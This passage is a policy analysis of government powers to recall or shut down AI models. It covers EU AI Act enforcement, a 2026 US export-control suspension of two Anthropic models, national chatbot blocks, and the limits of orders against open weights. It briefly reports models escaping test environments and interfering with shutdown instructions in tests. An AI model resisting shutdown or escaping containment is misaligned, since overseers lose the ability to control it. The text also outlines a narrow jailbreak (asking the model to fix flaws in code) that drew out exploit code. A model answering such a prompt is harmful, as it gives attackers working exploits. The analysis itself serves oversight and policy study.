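A case can also begin with a warning from the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel must agree, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

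Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their conduct, without a finding that they broke the law.

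If a hosted model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, its provider might commit to offering that capability only to security companies it has vetted. This could remove most of the danger while keeping the model available for ordinary uses such as writing letters. The procedural regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

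### When the Commission can request a recall

Article 93 allows three kinds of request, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

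The requirement for an evaluation appears only in the second item. On a literal reading, the Commission needs more evidence to request a new safeguard than a recall. Legislators are unlikely to have intended this. A provider would also argue that a recall is not "necessary" until the Commission has considered milder measures and can explain why they would fail. In practice, the Commission would be unwise to request a recall without an evaluation, except perhaps when a provider refuses to allow one.

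Article 93 sets no deadline for complying, and the Act defines recall only for AI systems. The Commission would therefore have to specify in each request what it wanted the provider to do and by when.

### How strong is a "request"?

A recall request under Article 93 is better read as an obligation than as voluntary, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". A company that can lawfully ignore a request should not face a fine for doing so. The wording of the Act does give a provider some reason to treat the request as voluntary, since Articles 91 and 92 both state that the provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests and Article 93 has no equivalent sentence.

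Descriptions of the power differ. Christoph writes that the Commission can "require" a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) makes a stronger claim in her headline, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, while the Commission's FAQ uses "requiring" for measures to reduce risk but only "requesting" for a recall. Christoph is right about the provider's legal position, but "block market access" overstates what the Commission can do under Article 93 if the provider refuses. A national authority that meets a refusal must itself restrict the AI system. Article 93 does not give the Commission a similar power over models, or let it order cloud companies to stop hosting one.

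The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If it earned €2 billion a year from the model in Europe, paying the fine might cost it less than complying, at least for a year. The Commission could probably make a new request and fine the company again for refusing it, although Article 101 does not address this.

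A daily penalty would work better against a company that keeps refusing. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set amounts, but does not specify when the Commission may impose them or how high they can be. Uuk pointed out this gap in the draft procedural regulation and asked the Commission to fill it. The final version sets time limits for imposing these penalties but no amount.

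The AI Office can already impose daily penalties when it orders the recall of an AI system it supervises, such as a chatbot that OpenAI runs on its own model. That order would not affect other companies' products that use the same model.

### Review by the Court of Justice

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider could therefore refuse a recall, wait for the fine and argue in court that the recall was unnecessary.

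It is less certain whether a provider could challenge the request before any fine. EU courts normally hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects. The threat of a fine suggests that a recall request has such effects, but the Commission could argue that it has only made a request and that the provider can contest any fine later. The provider would prefer an early ruling, because otherwise it must give up its European customers or risk a fine that the court could increase.

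### Interim measures

The procedural regulation gives the Commission a stronger power than Article 93 does. In urgent cases, the Commission can "order" interim measures by decision, including preventing a model from being made available on the market. It does not have to wait for harm to occur, but there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight.

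The Commission can order these measures only before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, since investigations of complex models may take a long time and a serious risk could emerge halfway through. He also asked the Commission to confirm that it could act against models already in use. The final text kept the limit and did not include the confirmation. That omission probably matters little for a hosted model, because its provider makes it available anew every day, but it could matter a great deal for copies that customers already hold.

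The legal basis for the power is also doubtful. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. Neither provision mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that legislators did not grant. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to prove the original breach and fine the provider for that instead.

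### When thousands of companies depend on the model

Suppose 5,000 European companies have built products on one hosted model, including a bank's customer service and a hospital's appointment system, and the Commission requests a recall. The provider would have to find out which of its customers serve people in the EU, including those that buy access through a cloud company, and cut them off. Copies of the model on customers' own servers would be harder to stop, and copies made from published weights would be harder still.

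The Commission addresses its request only to the model's provider, so a company that kept using its own copy of the model would not be disobeying the Commission. An authority that wanted to stop the company would have to bring a separate case against the company's AI system.

Article 93 does not entitle the 5,000 companies to notice, a transition period or a hearing. The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to comment before the Commission acts, because Article 94 applies that protection from the EU's general law on product checks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies that build on the model may complain to the AI Office about its provider. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them without a fine. The bank could therefore help start a case but would have no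 right to comment on a recall that took away its customer service.

Uuk warned that a provider might retaliate against a complainant by raising its prices or ending the service, and asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential. The final regulation protects business secrets and "other confidential information" but does not specifically mention a complainant's identity.

Unless the danger was too great to wait, the Commission could avoid much of this disruption by asking the provider to refuse new customers at once but give existing ones two months to move to another model. Even two months may be too short for a company with a high-risk system, which might need a new conformity assessment after the model is replaced. Article 93 already limits the Commission to what is "appropriate", so it could allow such transition periods without a change to the law, but affected companies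 can't count on getting one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but Euractiv had already reported the requests by then in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

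One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal discussions.

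Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request, according to Mondaq. Article 91 has no such exception for models, so the providers had to reply.

The requests followed the summer's incidents in which models got out of their test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, quotes a Commission spokesperson saying it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission added that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and was building secure facilities to test them itself.

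In October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The questions do not mean that any of these companies broke the law. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years.

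Older models have a longer grace period. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that full enforcement begins in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2, 2025. Until then, the Commission would find it hard to base a recall on a breach of duties that the provider still has time to meet.

The AI Office may also lack the staff for a contested recall. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Political pressure could also make the Commission cautious. Soares (2026) recounts in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million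 fine against Google under a different law. Campaigners quoted in the same article wanted the Commission to use its powers early because they expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

The Commission could in principle have requested a recall without the public knowing. The AI Office must inform the AI Board of any measure under Article 93, but neither that article nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to tell the public. A provider could remove a model from the European market without saying why, and its customers might never learn that the Commission had requested it.

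## What happened when governments took AI models out of service?

Governments that have taken AI models out of service have relied on laws written for other purposes, such as export control and data protection. In the largest case, a US Commerce Department order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Both returned within three weeks, although Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations. Authorities in Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia had earlier restricted ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, but only within their own countries.

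### From launch to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and replies that seem to involve help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A serious enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

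Researchers at Amazon, another Glasswing partner, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His main instruction, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He also threatened criminal charges, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

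Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, the company was given 90 minutes to comply, a deadline that Anthropic's own statements do not mention. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both models were off worldwide by midnight.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

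An online service can usually estimate a user's location from their internet address, but the address doesn't show the user's nationality. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a French engineer in Texas as a "deemed export". Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few organisations connected if they had vouched for their staff, much as the government allowed two weeks later, but arranging that in one evening under threat of prosecution would have been risky. Reddie notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but the practical difficulties are enough to explain it.

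Anthropic stopped both models in an evening, although no law had required it to have a way to shut them down. However, it could not take the narrower action the government had ordered. A law that requires only an off switch would not fix this problem, and even a duty to suspend individual accounts would help only if the company knew its users' nationalities.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the technical evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic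 understood it, the method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it.

Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said nobody had found one in Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of pre-launch testing by its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw, arguing that every developer's safeguards have such flaws and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

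The company later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same ones. Every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, they seriously weaken the case for the order, but they come from the company with the most to gain.

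Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* frames the disagreement as a choice between judging a model by the risk it adds beyond existing models and judging it by its capability alone. If added risk is the test, suspending Fable 5 achieved little, since an attacker could have done the same work with a rival model. Judging by capability alone could justify the suspension, but it would also justify restricting the rivals.

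The government had a better argument for a precautionary suspension of several days while experts checked the evidence. Fable 5 was three days old, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5, built on the same model, as more effective than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials had just learned of a jailbreak and could not know how much further it might reach, and a company can switch a hosted model back on. This argument does not explain why the government withheld its evidence from Anthropic, the only company that could fix the problem.

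### How the models came back

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why a worldwide suspension was justified.

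Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners and lifted the licence requirement for them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Although Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5, it presumably returned first because the government could name everyone who would use it.

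Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes his explanation that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. After the controls were lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about which other partners could have Mythos 5.

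The suspension therefore led Anthropic to promise changes in how it would release its next models. Mayer Brown adds that on June 26 another developer, at the government's request, limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners. No law required Anthropic's promises or set release conditions for either company, but both had a strong reason to consult the government before releasing a model.

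### An export law applied to a hosted service

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. The department had never used one to bar every foreign national from a product.

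According to Mayer Brown, the letter rested on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use it. The second ground fits the stated fear about China and Russia, but it is a weak basis for cutting off a user in Canada.

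More fundamentally, there may have been no export at all, since users of a hosted model never receive its weights. The department's export control bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those advisory opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau lacked it.

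Six days after the order, Lutnick received twelve questions from four members of the House of Representatives, including Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether he had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, what would persuade him to lift the controls and who would decide. They also asked whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

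A published procedure would have answered most of the members' questions in advance. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The secrecy also encouraged suspicion. Just Security notes that the Department of War had named Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to speculate that the government was singling the company out.

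The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods with serial numbers that inspectors can count. A hosted model also has a chokepoint, its provider's servers, which is why the June order took effect so quickly. R Street's argument is much stronger for models whose weights have been published.

### The effect on customers

Customers lost both models without warning but kept access to Anthropic's other models. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. Legion claimed that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, apparently before any court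 ruled on whether they were lawful.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it completely. Most could go back to what they had been using on June 8. Removing a model that companies had spent a year building into their products would be far more disruptive, and the June case provides little evidence about how that would go.

The suspension was intended to keep a hacking tool from adversaries, but it also affected people who used the tool for defensive work. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from partner countries. They had to wait longer than American defenders because the June 26 approval applied only to US organisations.

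In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute predicted that business customers would see a risk of losing access to future OpenAI and Google models too. Axios expected companies to spread their work across several suppliers. That is sensible protection against an order to one developer, but it would not help much if a government restricted several at once.

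### Earlier measures against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The first well-known removal was in Italy. On March 30, 2023, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. As with Fable 5, the order did not directly require a shutdown, and the company decided how to comply. OpenAI could limit its block to Italy because it only had to work out where users were.

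The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek on January 30, 2025, after the Chinese company claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before. In South Korea, the data protection commission recommended that DeepSeek pause its app while it fixed privacy problems. The company agreed and stopped new downloads on February 15, but people who already had the app could keep using it. In EU product law terms, this was closer to a withdrawal than a recall.

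In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, within their countries after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. The blocks did not require xAI to switch anything off.

| Measure | Legal basis | From order to effect | What stayed reachable | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Export control law | Less than seven hours | Anthropic's other models | New classifier and promises to the government; controls lifted after 18 days |
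| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law (GDPR) | One day | ChatGPT outside Italy, or through a virtual private network (VPN) | New privacy information, a way to object to training and age checks; back after four weeks |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | GDPR | Immediate in law; app already gone from stores | Published weights | No public sign that the Garante has lifted it |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Data protection law, through a recommendation | Within days | Website, installed apps and published weights | Changes to privacy practices; downloads resumed after ten weeks |
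| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Laws on online services and communications | Same day | The social network X; Grok through a VPN | Promised safeguards; access back after about three weeks in Indonesia and 12 days in Malaysia |

The reach of each measure depended on which government acted. The United States could stop Fable 5 everywhere because US courts can punish Anthropic, an American company. Italy could make OpenAI leave the Italian market, and Indonesia could block Grok on its own network, but neither could stop people abroad from using the models. A country that depends on foreign models can therefore lose one because of another government's decision, even though it cannot shut that model down itself.

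Italy was more open about what ChatGPT's return required than the United States was about Fable 5's. On April 11, 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, published a list of changes that OpenAI had to make, most of them by April 30. OpenAI restored the service on April 28. No comparable list was public for Fable 5, so Anthropic's customers and competitors could not tell what would end the suspension.

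All these companies either cooperated or lost access to a market, and none of the models acted to prevent its own shutdown. Enforcing a shutdown would be much harder if a developer refused to switch off its servers or an AI agent interfered. The DeepSeek measures also did not affect copies of its R1 model that people had already downloaded.

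## Which copies and effects can a shutdown or recall order not reach?

A shutdown or recall order works best on copies that the developer runs itself. It cannot directly stop copies on other people's computers, and it is hard to enforce against a host in another country. Even a successful order may harm people who relied on the model, or achieve little because a similar model is available. Legislators could reduce most of these problems but probably could not eliminate any of them.

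### Published weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete them from its own page and ask other websites to do the same, but it cannot switch off copies people have already downloaded. Whoever holds a copy chooses the software that runs it and can run it offline, so the developer cannot send it a command to stop. An off switch in the accompanying software would not help much, since the holder could use different software. Training the model to refuse certain work is also unreliable, because people with the weights can often easily reverse such training, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

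The number of copies can be very large. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives for its Qwen family of open-weight models. Hugging Face counted about 2 billion downloads on its own site in the first seven months of 2026, and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* explains that Alibaba's figure also includes other platforms. Neither download figure shows how many copies are in use, since a company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers.

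Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in 2026, according to a Hugging Face estimate quoted by Constellation Research. At that rate, they would add about 4,000 more in the three weeks that Article 79 of the EU AI Act can give a company to recall a system.

A law could do more to prevent new downloads than to reach copies people already have. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of repositories (the pages that hold a project's files) account for 99.2% of downloads of open models, so removing a few popular pages could prevent most downloads from a site. An authority could also order the site to block new uploads of the same files, which the site could recognise by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes the hash, so the site would have to find derivatives in other ways, such as searching for pages that name the original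 model.

Hosting sites already remove some models voluntarily, but not consistently. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. SB 1047 would not have changed this because, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it placed duties only on model developers and computing cluster operators.

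An authority could order a cloud company to stop running a particular model. The company can comply fairly easily if it offers the model as its own service. If a customer installs the model on rented machines, the company may not know which model is running, and inspecting the machines could expose confidential data. A law could limit such inspections to customers the authority has reason to suspect.

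An authority can also order people and companies to stop using their copies, if it can find those users. The US Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is hard to track. The committee compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Removing that equipment took years and cost billions of dollars. Software is usually quicker to replace than network equipment, but harder to find.

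The Trump administration is considering making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials want to discourage that use, but the disclosures would also show an authority which companies to send an order to. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. If Airbnb runs the weights on its own servers, Alibaba cannot disable them, but the US government could order Airbnb to stop using them.

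Private users are much harder to reach. A legislature could ban possession of a model, but enforcing the ban would mean searching people's computers. It could instead require the developer to disable every copy, but that would amount to banning publication of the model, as critics of SB 1047's early drafts argued in 2024.

### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case. Early the next month someone posted a link to the model on 4chan, an anonymous web forum, and copies soon spread through BitTorrent, according to CyberScoop. There was no central website from which the copies could be withdrawn.

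On March 20, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing website, which applied it to a network of 403 repositories. These apparently contained a script for downloading the weights rather than the weights themselves, so taking down the repositories would have made LLaMA harder to find but left the BitTorrent copies available.

A developer whose weights leak has a stronger legal position than one that published them, because it never gave the public permission to copy them. But Meta's takedown notice came more than two weeks after the leak, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all. A law could give authorities a clear power to have stolen weights taken down within hours. This would help only with public leaks, because a criminal group or foreign intelligence service would probably keep stolen weights to itself.

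The law can therefore do more before a theft than after it, by requiring good security, as SB 1047 did, and by limiting how many people hold copies. The LLaMA leak also shows that giving weights to trusted researchers is much harder to reverse than letting them use a hosted model, because a single recipient can publish the weights.

### Hosts in other countries

A country can pass a law about a model that runs abroad, but its officials generally cannot enter a foreign data centre or seize servers there without the other country's consent. To enforce an order, the country has to act on something within its own jurisdiction, such as the company's local staff, bank accounts or customers. This limit applies to hosted models as well as published ones.

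An American court could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Alibaba's Qwen models. Hugging Face could delete the files for users everywhere, but Alibaba could keep offering them on ModelScope, its own distribution platform. The United States could threaten Alibaba's American business or block ModelScope on American networks. Neither step would delete files in China, and some Americans would get around the block with a VPN.

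According to TNW, the Chinese government has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. It could stop Alibaba from publishing the next version of Qwen, but it could not take back the versions that people abroad already have.

The UK government was therefore right that a domestic emergency power cannot stop a model everywhere. Countries could make their orders reach further by agreeing to enforce one another's, much as EU member states do under the AI Act, though people could still host the files in a country outside the agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest and recommends work on tools for tracing harmful models. Governments might find it easier to cooperate on tracing than on shutdowns, because helping to identify a model does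 not commit them to banning it.

### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a model can itself cause harm. Suppose an ambulance service uses a hosted model to transcribe emergency calls and flag the most urgent. If an authority suddenly shuts the model down, the dispatchers have to sort every call themselves, perhaps with fewer staff than before the service adopted it. A patient could die because of the delay, even if the model had been sorting calls correctly and the authority acted because hackers were misusing it elsewhere.

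A fallback model would reduce this danger. The ambulance service could switch to an earlier version or to another company's model, provided it had tested the replacement on its own calls. An earlier version might share the fault that led to the order, so the service would also need a procedure that works without AI. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that organisations should start by listing which models each of their processes depends on. He thought smaller companies were at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

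Notice periods suit some dangers better than others. If the model rates one kind of emergency slightly too low, the authority could allow a month for the change while dispatchers check those calls by hand. If criminals are using the model to break into hospitals, a month's notice would let the attacks continue for another month. In that case, the authority could cut off the general public at once but let the ambulance service and other known users continue for a limited time. The US Commerce Department did something similar when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before lifting the controls completely.

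A law could require providers to keep an earlier version ready and require essential services to test their fallbacks regularly. SB 1047 and H.R. 9917 called only for developers or officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure.

Some organisations will prefer a fallback that nobody else can switch off. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, it first used hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own machines. AISI also lists as a benefit of open weights that providers can't change or retire a model already in use. Frequent or unpredictable shutdown orders could therefore push careful businesses towards models that no authority can easily stop.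 Clear criteria and reasonable notice would weaken that incentive.

### How soon would a substitute arrive?

Removing a model keeps its capabilities out of reach only until another model can do the same things. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models (those whose weights are kept private) by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

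The lag for a particular dangerous skill may be longer. AISI estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, and an October estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page was six to seven months. The table shows roughly how much delay an authority would gain by removing a closed model if no rival closed model had the same capability.

| Age of the model when removed | Delay if open models trail by four months | Delay if they trail by seven months |
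|---|---|---|
| Just released | Four months | Seven months |
| Three months | One month | Four months |
| Six months | None | One month |

A slow procedure could use up the whole delay. If a case took eight months, as in the earlier example of the hiring system, open models would probably catch up before it ended. The delay could also be much shorter than the table suggests, since customers may be able to switch to another hosted model the same day. Anthropic's own tests suggested that customers could get the abilities that led to Fable 5's suspension from other hosted models.

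Open models could take longer to catch up with an unusually advanced model. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether they will match the large jumps it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Removing a model early might also slow its competitors, because a model that is no longer available to the public is harder to copy through distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

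Even a few months could be valuable if software companies used them to fix vulnerabilities that the model can find. They would help less against a model that writes convincing scam messages, because there is no equivalent fix. A law could also apply the same standard to every hosted model with a dangerous capability, so that an order against one company did not send its users to a competitor. It could not enforce that standard on copies of open-weight models that people already have. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that users had not yet received, for about $1,000 each.

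### What an authority can still reach

An authority can still stop much of a published model's future use, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company rather than downloading them. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Straits Times. Ordering companies to stop hosting such models would cut off their customers without anyone having to find downloaded copies.

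An authority can also order a developer within its jurisdiction to stop publishing updates. Existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models. They would also miss later safety improvements, so the authority might allow updates that only fix faults.

Developers can most easily stop the copies they host themselves, but a legal duty to have a shutdown mechanism does not prove that the mechanism works. Some models have interfered with shutdown instructions in tests. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals cited by ITPro, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Regular drills, like those in Sobel's proposed clause for British data centres, would reveal such problems before an emergency.

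Large-scale computing is another point of control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are a more promising chokepoint than files, because someone has to manufacture and ship them. Chip controls become less effective over time for any given level of capability, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year or less. But running thousands of agents at once still takes far more computing power than running one, and an authority can order a data centre in its own country to stop running them.

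## How do legal definitions of serious incidents use irreversibility?

An authority can order a shutdown or recall only if it knows that something has gone wrong, and it often depends on the company to report the problem. The EU AI Act makes irreversibility part of its definition of a serious incident, but only for disruptions of critical infrastructure. American laws and bills instead set thresholds for deaths and damage, or list events such as the theft of a model's weights.

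### One word in Article 3(49)

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving the system, is serious if it causes any of these outcomes, even indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
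- serious harm to property or the environment

Only the infrastructure clause mentions irreversibility. A disruption of critical infrastructure, meaning the assets and networks that an essential service needs, must be both serious and irreversible, because "and" joins the two adjectives. A grave outage that engineers repair may therefore not qualify, however many people it affected. Harm to health doesn't have to be irreversible, so a patient who recovers fully after a month in intensive care has still suffered serious harm.

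The wording seems deliberate, since Recital 155, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces next to the Act's reporting rules, repeats "serious and irreversible". A narrow definition also protects authorities from too many reports about ordinary breakdowns, though the word "serious" alone would exclude most of those.

### Two days to find out

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The maximum periods run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

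- two days for an incident under the infrastructure clause, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

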